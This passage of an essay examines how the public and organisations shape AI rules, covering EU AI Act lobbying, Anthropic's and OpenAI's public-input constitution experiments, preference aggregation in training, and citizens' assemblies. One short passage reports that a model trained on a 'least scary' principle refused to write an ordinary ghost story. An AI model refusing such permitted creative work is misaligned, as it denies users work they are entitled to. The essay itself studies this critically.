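The record companies and the performers' societies disagree most directly. If licensing depends on contractual freedom, a musician gets whatever her contract with the label gives her. AEPO-ARTIS had warned in January that voluntary collective licensing would not restore "the bargaining power of any individual performer" against large technology and media companies. A guaranteed payment would help musicians who lack that power, though it would do less for one who would rather refuse the use of her work than be paid for it.

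The societies also have an interest of their own, since they would collect the money. They call the performers' demand "unanimous and clear" but don't report asking the performers, who number about 650,000 by the societies' estimate of how many their members represent.

The dispute became public in June 2026, when a letter coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, called on companies to stop opting artists into AI deals by default and to stop forcing AI clauses on them. Thirty-one organisations signed it, including the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. Both alliances had signed the July 2025 statement alongside the international federations of record companies and music publishers, whose industries they were now criticising.

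The 31 organisations said that labels and publishers tell AI companies to ask permission but won't give artists the same right, as AXS TV reported in *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*. The record companies' federation replied that its members were "leading the fight to protect artists' and songwriters' rights", and that they had sued infringers and developed new licences. About two weeks earlier, an American musicians' union had sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI music companies without paying or crediting the musicians who played on them.

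Some of this disagreement arose after July 2025, as labels' deals with AI companies gave artists more to argue about. But the musicians' statement of 2024 and the authors' letter of June 2025 show that the question of who may give permission was already open. An official who read only the joint statement would have learned that 40 organisations were unhappy with AI companies, but not whether a licence from a record label would satisfy a session musician.

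### The campaign to delay the AI Act

On 3 July 2025 more than 45 companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, jointly asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. SAP and Spotify belonged to the initiative but did not sign the request, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), which gives no reason.

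It is unclear how unusual it was not to sign, because reports of the initiative's size differ. BeBeez described it as a coalition of 60 companies, while Silicon Canals reported more than 120 industrial leaders and AI innovators. The 46 signatories could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 77% of the coalition.

Companies with different interests can easily agree to ask for a delay. A company that trains models, one that sells recruitment software and an airline that buys AI tools can all use more time, and they don't have to agree on what the rules should eventually require. The signatories also wanted simpler rules that would benefit "SMEs, start-ups, scale-ups and large established companies alike", as quoted in Quinn's report on the letter. Simplifying the rules in a way that benefits all of these companies is harder. If the EU excused small developers from some of their paperwork, Airbus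 would save nothing and, like the buyers of AI that SBS represents, might get less information about the software it buys.

Even a delay could affect the signatories differently. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give technical information to companies that build products on it. Postponing that duty would save Mistral work, but a manufacturer that builds on its model might want the information sooner. Manufacturers signed the letter too, perhaps because they cared more about delaying their own duties, or because they didn't mind waiting for the information. The reason can't be determined from a joint letter.

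A few days earlier, dozens of start-ups, including the AI video company Synthesia and the scooter company Voi, had also published a letter asking the EU to pause enforcement, BeBeez reported. So there is no sign that large and small companies disagreed about the pause itself. Any disagreement would have been about the simpler rules that were supposed to follow it, and companies could call for a pause without settling that.

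The Commission refused the next day. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 as planned, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI. Companies that make or use high-risk systems might therefore get the delay they had asked for, while Mistral and other model developers already had to comply with new duties.

The letter may have contributed to this, but the technical standards were also late, and Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany had shown interest in a delay. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said in early June that postponing parts of the Act should remain possible if the standards weren't ready, Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe.

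## Public input into AI constitutions

A joint letter combines positions that each signatory had already compiled from its own members' views. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried asking individuals directly how an AI model should behave. In these experiments, no federation could drop an awkward issue or treat a member's silence as consent, so any preferences still lost must have been lost for other reasons.

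In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method for training AI models on a constitution, a written set of principles. The model answers a prompt, such as a request for help with a burglary, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such answers more likely.

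OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Anyone can read a principle in a written constitution and object to it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that such a constitution is more transparent than the choices of crowdworkers, from which models often learn instead.

### A thousand Americans propose rules

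In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

The researchers invited only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this screening had attracted a lot of spam. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having discussed generative AI in the past month. Someone whose only contact with AI was the software that assigned her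 shifts could easily have been excluded.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, and they couldn't discuss anything with each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per participant.

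The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected as irrelevant, for example, "The AI should report illegal activity" and a demand that it keep up with current events, because a new constitution could not give the model either ability. They would presumably also have rejected the Dutch warehouse worker's demand that a manager approve late changes to shifts. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment on chatbots, but it means the company had already decided which questions about AI the public could answer.

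### A score for agreement between groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups. It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies a statement's approval rates across the groups. For each group, Polis estimates the approval rate as

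(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

and the score is the product of these estimates. The added constants prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. If one person in a group has seen a statement and agreed with it, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100%, and if nobody has seen it, the estimate is a half.

The constants hardly matter when there are many votes, so these examples ignore them. A statement with 90% approval in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while one with 70% in both scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With the group sizes that Polis found, the first statement would have about 72% approval overall and the second 70%, so a simple vote count would rank the first higher.

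To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models. There were 95, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number of ideas. They did this mainly to avoid disrupting a training procedure that they hadn't adapted. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. A statement with 85% approval in both groups would have just missed it, and one that the first group approved unanimously still needed 72% approval from the second.

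The cut-off also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% approval in each of five groups would score only 0.44, although no more people object to it. Anyone who reuses the method with a public that splits into more groups would have to choose a new cut-off, and no choice is obviously correct.

### What the score leaves out

Two of the statements excluded for lack of support across the two groups were near-opposites. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial, and only one of these, on conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the finished constitution.

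Users will still ask the model about liberty and welfare if its constitution omits such statements, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. An official who receives a lowest common denominator position at least knows that she still has to decide the disputed point, but when the model settles it, the decision may go unnoticed.

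The score protects large minorities. A majority alone could not have put a principle into this constitution, although Caputo calls the process a kind of majority rule. The smaller group, about a third of the participants, could keep out any statement that more than 28% of its members did not support. A "pass" counted against a statement as much as a "disagree" did, unlike in a federation that treats silence as consent. Counting passes this way also makes it harder for a statement to succeed if many people have no view on its subject.

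Polis protects a small minority only if it puts them in a group of their own. Suppose 30 of the 1,002 participants have speech impairments and use AI to talk on the phone. They all oppose a rule that an AI must always announce itself, because people hang up when it does. Everyone else supports the rule. If the 30 are spread evenly across the two groups, about 97% of each group supports the rule, so it scores 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, close to the highest score in the real experiment (0.96). If the 30 had their own group, the score would be almost zero. But Polis forms its groups from people's votes on all the statements, and 30 people who agree about phone calls may disagree about everything else.

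People outside the United States had no vote, and the thousand members of the public who took part did less for them than a few Anthropic employees had. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers offered participants a statement on respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution has no principle devoted to it.

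The opposite happened with disability. The public constitution says answers should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. Anthropic's did not specifically mention this. Disabled people didn't need to be a separate group to get this included, because nearly everyone else agreed. A minority can therefore do well under a consensus score when its demand doesn't burden other people, and the people with the phone calls would lose because their demand does.

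### From votes to a model

Three researchers merged overlapping statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, about half of which overlapped in content with Anthropic's 58. The public's version emphasised objectivity more and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

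The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and maths tests. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a margin that works out at about 53% to 47%.

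A sample of Americans had asked for an impartial model. On a survey of political opinions, the resulting public model's answers matched the views of every part of the American political spectrum slightly less well than the other model's did. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give opinions more often.

None of these tests measures whether the model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues noted in *C3AI* (2025) that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Sample conversations from Huang and colleagues' paper suggest that the principles had some effect, though perhaps not always the one that voters wanted. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story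 about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one about a girl alone at home.

People who agreed that an AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats or of robots taking over, and probably few of them wanted to ban ghost stories. The process preserved their votes at every stage but may have lost what they meant. Showing participants example answers before they voted, as the researchers suggest for future work, would probably have revealed this.

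### OpenAI asks about answers

For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI did show people answers. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. The Dutch warehouse worker could have taken part, since the sample included people in the Netherlands.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable. For each one, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to cover different realistic opinions. The range of answers matters because people can only express a preference that the options allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, shows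 that candidate answers that are too alike hide some of the main ways in which people's values differ.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

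An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagrees with the Spec on a fifth of comparisons, or that a fifth of people disagree with it on everything, which would be a much bigger problem. The model that did the ranking had also been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec's text.

To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI had an AI model suggest changes to the Spec and keep those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

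According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, one change OpenAI adopted clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards.

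OpenAI had a good argument for setting aside participants' preferences on political targeting. A participant who judges one tailored leaflet may see nothing wrong with it, and would have to consider ten million of them to see the danger. But the company could have put this argument to the participants and asked them again. Instead, its staff decided which preferences the public would have given up on reflection, much as a federation's leaders do when they write to officials on their members' behalf.

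The two rejected ideas are at least on record, along with the reasons for rejecting them. OpenAI also published the participants' rankings and explanations, and Huang and colleagues released the votes and statements from their study. Outsiders can therefore compare what people wanted with what the companies did, which they can't do with ETUC's comments on the AI standards.

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers followed up with a method for recording reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) combined contested prompts with participants' own criteria for a good answer. They found that scores based on these criteria predicted how people would rank answers the researchers had held back. A developer can use such criteria to look for an answer that was not among the four options offered.

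### Whole constitutions and single principles

Both companies judged principles or answers one at a time. An experiment at Duke University suggests that this can produce a constitution that people wouldn't choose. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), a method that uses language models to write a constitution from things people have already said.

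The method draws on people's written reasons for preferring one answer to another, and on survey responses about what they wanted from AI in general. The survey was part of PRISM, a dataset by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) covering 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A language model turns each comment into one or more principles, groups similar principles and summarises each group. The method then scores the summaries and keeps the best.

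The researchers compared GCAI's constitution with one from an earlier method, which infers principles only from which answers people preferred. Both had ten principles. Nearly all of the earlier method's principles were about style, such as giving detailed answers and using clear paragraphs, while GCAI's included avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias.

Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 preferred GCAI's for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated single principles without knowing which constitution they came from, the earlier method's principles had slightly higher average ratings on all nine measures, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

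Participants most often gave factual accuracy as their reason for preferring one constitution to the other, yet it came only tenth when people rated the 20 principles separately. The likely explanation is that nobody objects to a rule about clear paragraphs, and people notice that a constitution has ten rules on style and none on harm only when they look at the whole list.

This problem affects any process that picks principles by their individual scores, including Collective Constitutional AI. The public constitution has several principles on honesty and accuracy, one favouring responses that are "more convenient", and one against "jealousy towards humans". Each had broad support, but nobody asked the participants whether they would adopt all 75 together. A final vote between two or three complete drafts would be an easy way to find out.

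The 41 votes are weaker evidence of how good GCAI's constitution is, because it was compared with a weak alternative. The earlier method had no access to the survey, where people talked about fairness and safety far more often. Bell and colleagues regard their method's output as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone uses it. The two constitutions did lead to different behaviour, though. The researchers trained a model on each and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They coded 11% of the GCAI model's responses as containing harmful or violent suggestions, against 37% of the other model's.

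### How much reaches the models people use

Public input has had only a modest influence on the constitutions of commercial models. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from its experiment, respect for disability rights, to the models' constitution. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document, after seeking feedback on it from outside experts.

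By February 2025, OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and it said then that it wanted much broader public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* now lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. But OpenAI also said in the August study that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that no user or business customer can override.

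There are decent reasons for this caution. A thousand people who spend an hour on a survey haven't worked out how a rule will interact with the rest of the Spec, and some of the highest rules exist to prevent disasters that few participants will have considered. Still, if a company adopts the suggestions it already agreed with and postpones the others, it learns from the public without giving the public any power.

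### Strong preferences in pooled comparisons

Even a constitution that perfectly reflected the public's views would determine only part of a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's experiment, both models also learned to be helpful from the same human feedback. People usually give such feedback by picking the better of two answers. Developers commonly pool everyone's choices and train the model as though one person had made them all.

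In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used distortion, the ratio that also measures losses from voting in stages, to calculate how much benefit can be lost this way. They assumed that people choose with some randomness. If an answer is worth *d* more to someone than the alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1, she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how reliably her choices follow her preferences.

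The randomness in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are, because people with a weak preference more often pick the answer they like less. Suppose β is 10, and 60 of 100 users prefer answer A by 0.1 while the other 40 prefer B by 1. Each of the 60 picks A only 73% of the time, and the 40 almost always pick B. B wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, which is the right result because the 40 have far more at stake.

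But how often people choose an option soon stops showing how strongly they prefer it. If the 60 prefer A by 0.3, they pick it 95% of the time, and A wins 57% of the comparisons, even though its average benefit is 0.18 (60% of 0.3), compared with 0.4 for B. The 40 care more than three times as much as the 60, but they were already choosing B nearly every time, so they could not show a stronger preference by choosing it more often.

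In the worst case, the standard training methods have a distortion of at least roughly β. When developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even without limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. Its worst-case distortion is only about β/2, which Gölz and co-authors proved is the best any method can guarantee from comparison data.

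These are worst cases, and real users may be much less divided. Developers can also lose minority preferences before training starts. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, note that developers often filter out examples on which raters disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. They add that a model that maximises average preference "may be well-aligned to no one in particular". Asking people how much an answer matters to them would help, but anyone who realised that stronger preferences counted for more would have a reason to exaggerate.

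### Giving minorities a share of the list

A consensus score can protect a group from principles it dislikes, but it doesn't give the group any that it particularly wants. Proportional selection rules are designed to give groups principles they want. Bachmann and colleagues list multi-winner voting, the branch of social choice theory that studies these rules, among the tools for collective decisions about AI.

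Suppose 100 people choose ten principles. Eighty of them approve of one set of ten statements, and the other 20 approve of a completely different ten. If the most popular statements win, the larger group's statements fill the whole list. If each bloc forms an opinion group, every statement gets a consensus score of zero, because nobody in one of the two groups approves of it. A proportional rule gives eight principles to the group of 80 and two to the group of 20.

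One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each person 0.1 in imaginary money. Each principle costs 1, so the 100 people can afford ten together. The supporters of a principle split its cost equally, and the rule repeatedly selects the principle that costs each supporter least. The 80 people pay 0.0125 each per principle and run out of money after eight. The 20 pay 0.05 each per principle and can afford two.

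For any number of people *n* and principles *k*, the rule guarantees that if at least ℓ × *n*/*k* people all approve of the same ℓ statements, at least one of them will approve of ℓ or more principles on the final list. With 1,002 people and 75 principles, if 14 people approve of the same statement (ℓ = 1), at least one of them will approve of a principle on the list.

This guarantee might not help the 30 people with speech impairments at all, because it counts any principle they approve of, presumably including honesty. If there are enough statements that everyone likes, the rule selects those first because they take the least from each supporter's voting budget, and nobody has any budget left for other statements. Anthropic's participants agreed on so much that this could well have happened.

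It would be better to ask each participant to mark the five statements that matter most to them, and to apply the proportional rule only to those marks. Alternatively, the organisers could reserve some places for statements that a minority strongly supports, as some advocacy organisations in Strolovitch's study did with their agendas. Either change would recover some information about strength of preference, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge was missing from their method.

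The guarantee also assumes that everyone has voted on every statement. Each of Anthropic's participants voted on about 38 of the 275, so if 14 people shared a demand, only about two would have voted on it. Organisers can reduce the problem by showing people the statements they are most likely to care about, but they have to guess which those are.

Proportional lists can also contain contradictory principles. A constitution might include one that puts liberty first and another that puts the common good first. If each stage of training picks principles at random, the model would learn from both, roughly in proportion to their numbers, and might reach a sensible compromise or become unpredictable. Some minorities also want things that no constitution should contain. If 14 people are enough to add a principle to the list, 14 people who hate immigrants can add one. A proportional rule therefore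 needs limits that no vote can override, and at present the company would have to write them.

GCAI groups the survey comments using a proportional method, which is meant to keep different sets of values represented. But it then scores the groups by how similar the comments within them are, and keeps only the five highest-scoring groups for the final list. A value that many people expressed in different ways could therefore be dropped in favour of one that a few people expressed in almost the same words.

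### What organisations know that a sample doesn't

A random sample of the public doesn't depend on large members or their dues, and it can include people who have never joined an organisation. But the people in it generally know little about how a model works or what has gone wrong elsewhere. For example, most people would have approved of "manage risks to the organisation" in a vote. It took experts who knew the AI Act to object to that definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001.

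Survey participants also disperse when the survey closes. Anthropic's participants could not check whether "least scary" had made the model refuse to tell ghost stories, or complain if it had. An organisation can test the model after each release and keep track of what the company promised. If the company ignores it, the organisation can go to the press, a regulator or a court, as the musicians' union did with the record labels, although none of this makes it representative.

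Disability organisations and the public sample could do different jobs. Before the vote, the organisations could have told Anthropic about phone calls and proposed an exception for people who use AI to speak. The sample could then have read the organisations' reasons and voted on the rule with and without the exception. The organisations would have supplied an option that the public was unlikely to think of, without deciding how many people supported it. Later, the organisations could have phoned the finished model to check what it did.

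## Citizen deliberation and machine-written summaries

The Americans who proposed rules for Anthropic's chatbot voted alone and couldn't discuss anything. A citizens' panel, also called a citizens' assembly or jury, gives people time to learn about a subject and change each other's minds. The organisers invite people at random and draw lots among those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups, bring their results to the whole panel, and agree on recommendations.

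But citizens' assemblies are small, typically 50 to 200 people (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*). If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of its members. For a panel of 200, the chance is about 2%.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. The centre's report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part.

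Only about 2.5% of the people invited volunteered. The organisers think short deadlines and the technical subject discouraged some people who didn't feel familiar with AI. To make the group more representative, they gave volunteers different chances of selection, which corrected some of the imbalance.

| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
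| Political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers measured and used. Participants voted regularly, very few were unemployed, and most came from households with at least enough money. The assembly took two full weekends, so the Dutch warehouse worker would have needed to swap her shifts and find someone to look after her child. The final report mentions neither payment nor childcare. Participants did get help at the assembly from facilitators, who ran the discussions, and from an exercise that made them aware that some of them might speak much more than others.

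In an exit survey, 39 participants in the Swiss discussions reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but the final report doesn't give its size or compare participants with people who didn't take part. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change came from the discussions and how much from other influences, such as that month's news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* does include such a comparison. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, and the organisers compared them with 273 people who had not taken part.

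The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal office for AI and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No authority had promised to act on them. The organisers call the proposals a "working basis" for debate, and one organiser, Marcel Salathé, hopes to extend the process to the rest of the country, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

California has gone a little further. In May 2026 the state opened a questionnaire on AI and work to all residents, with live discussions planned for a smaller group that reflects the state's workforce (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). The questionnaire closed on 2 July and the discussions followed (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). An executive order tells state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable" (California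 Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). That gives agencies wide discretion to ignore a finding, though people can at least ask them why they did.

### From small groups to the plenary

The Swiss participants still had to turn 40 people's opinions into one text. On the second day, small groups suggested issues and the plenary voted on them, which left eight clusters. On the third day, the assembly reduced these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. The final report doesn't name the dropped theme. Five groups of about eight people then set objectives for one issue each, so most participants had no part in drafting the objectives for the other four.

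The plenary discussed every proposal on the last day and voted where it had to choose. Editors changed the wording on a large screen while everybody watched, which is far more open than a federation's secretariat merging comments by email. Participants rated their satisfaction with the result at 10.4 out of 11 on average. But the published text gives no vote counts, so an official can't tell whether a proposal won by 38 to 2 or by 21 to 19.

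The strongest consensus in the questionnaire was that AI systems should always tell people when they are dealing with a machine, with 90% agreeing and 2% disagreeing. None of the proposals directly requires this. The assembly instead proposed a label for human creations. Perhaps the participants thought disclosure was too obvious to mention, or expected the proposed rules on good practice to cover it. Either way, someone who read only the proposals would not learn of this consensus.

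Jobs, by contrast, gained prominence in the assembly. Only about 17% of respondents chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers as one of their two political priorities, but the assembly made work one of its five issues. It also wanted Swiss umbrella organisations and unions to spend part of their funds on retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. The assembly had more room to include jobs because it chose five issues rather than two, so this needn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

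The Belgian panel of 2024 handled late objections differently. According to the panel's report, available from Missions Publiques, members commented on the final text on the last day, and the organisers either worked each comment into the text or added it at the end. Umbrella organisations could add a similar appendix with almost no effort, and it would preserve objections that a vote would hide.

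### Organisations as hosts, funders and witnesses

Organisations are still involved when members of the public do the deliberating, because somebody has to pay for the panel, choose the question and find the speakers.

In Switzerland, EPFL's AI Center funded the assembly together with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. The center's co-director, Salathé, gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second. One of the assembly's proposals asks for long-term funding for AI research and mentions EPFL as a possible recipient, along with Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to develop.

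There is no sign that anyone steered the participants towards this. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and in the earlier questionnaire universities and research institutes were already the most trusted organisations. But people would reasonably be suspicious if a union federation held an assembly, gave the opening talk and ended up with a proposal to fund unions. The speakers named in the final report include two members of parliament but nobody from a union or a consumer organisation. Adding one or two speakers from such groups would have been an easy way to widen the range of options.

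An umbrella organisation can also hold its own citizens' jury. In late 2024, IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, science and industry, brought together 24 people, chosen to represent the population, to consider AI in healthcare. They made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A jury gives the organisation evidence that doesn't depend on which members reply to its emails. However, this one represented the Irish public rather than patients, so it couldn't replace asking the members.

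In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the project, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing an action.

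Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build agents. A participant could object to a particular use, but someone who wanted companies not to build agents at all would have had to go beyond the questions asked. Checking the briefing for balance doesn't help much, because a balanced briefing can still address the wrong question. Meta's account also doesn't name any product decision that the forum changed.

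Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes an earlier Meta forum, with about 900 participants in five countries, in which experts in the plenary sessions answered questions drawn from the small groups. Under that format, the warehouse worker's question about nursery hours would have to interest her own group before an expert could hear it. Like the votes on questions during the drafting of the EU's code, this favours common concerns over unusual ones.

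Permanent panels might be cheaper than recruiting new people every time. Steele's *Connected Conversation* reports a call for standing public panels because they would avoid repeated recruitment and training. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that an assembly of stakeholders recommended a standing assembly for the UK. But people who sit on a panel for years become insiders, so a permanent panel would need to replace some of its members regularly.

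### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a system that does part of a human mediator's job. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each person in a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
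2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the top statements.
5. People criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a new set of statements.

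The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Suppose five workers consider three rules for shift software: the software explains each shift, a manager approves every late change, or, as a compromise, a manager approves late changes only for people with fixed care hours. Two workers rank the explanation first and approval of every change last, and two have the opposite ranking. The fifth ranks the compromise first. The compromise beats each of the other rules by three votes to two, although only one worker ranks it first.

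If the fifth worker had the same ranking as the first two, the explanation would win three to two, however strongly the other two felt. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine used predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings to try to account for strength of preference. In one version, only the most dissatisfied person counted. Tessler and colleagues point out that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people.

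*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference. But the system wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After people sent in their criticisms, the revised statements gave minority views more than their share. One possible reason is that people who already like a statement have little to criticise, so most of the useful suggestions come from those who don't. The reverse happens in a federation that counts silence as consent. The extra weight for minority views may even be an advantage for a group that has to live with the result.

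Most of the criticism since then has concerned the system's aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and doesn't inform them itself. The machine could therefore replace part of a panel's small-group work, but not the expert hearings.

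People also still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The warehouse worker could then take part without giving up two weekends. But her representative would have to hold out for the manager's approval as stubbornly as she would, and *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. The result may not carry over from a reasoning task to a conflict of interests. Before using AI representatives to make policy, it would still be sensible to compare their concessions with those the people they represent would have made.

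### Summaries of hundreds of comments

Officials who receive hundreds of comments usually need a summary that covers the disagreements. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write such summaries. They asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions on ten questions about subjects from tipping to refugee policy, with 300 people answering each question. Eighteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then summarised the answers.

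To find out whether people felt represented, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people, who wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on a five-point scale for criteria including how far it reflected their perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions were far from perfect, correlating with people's ratings at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20.

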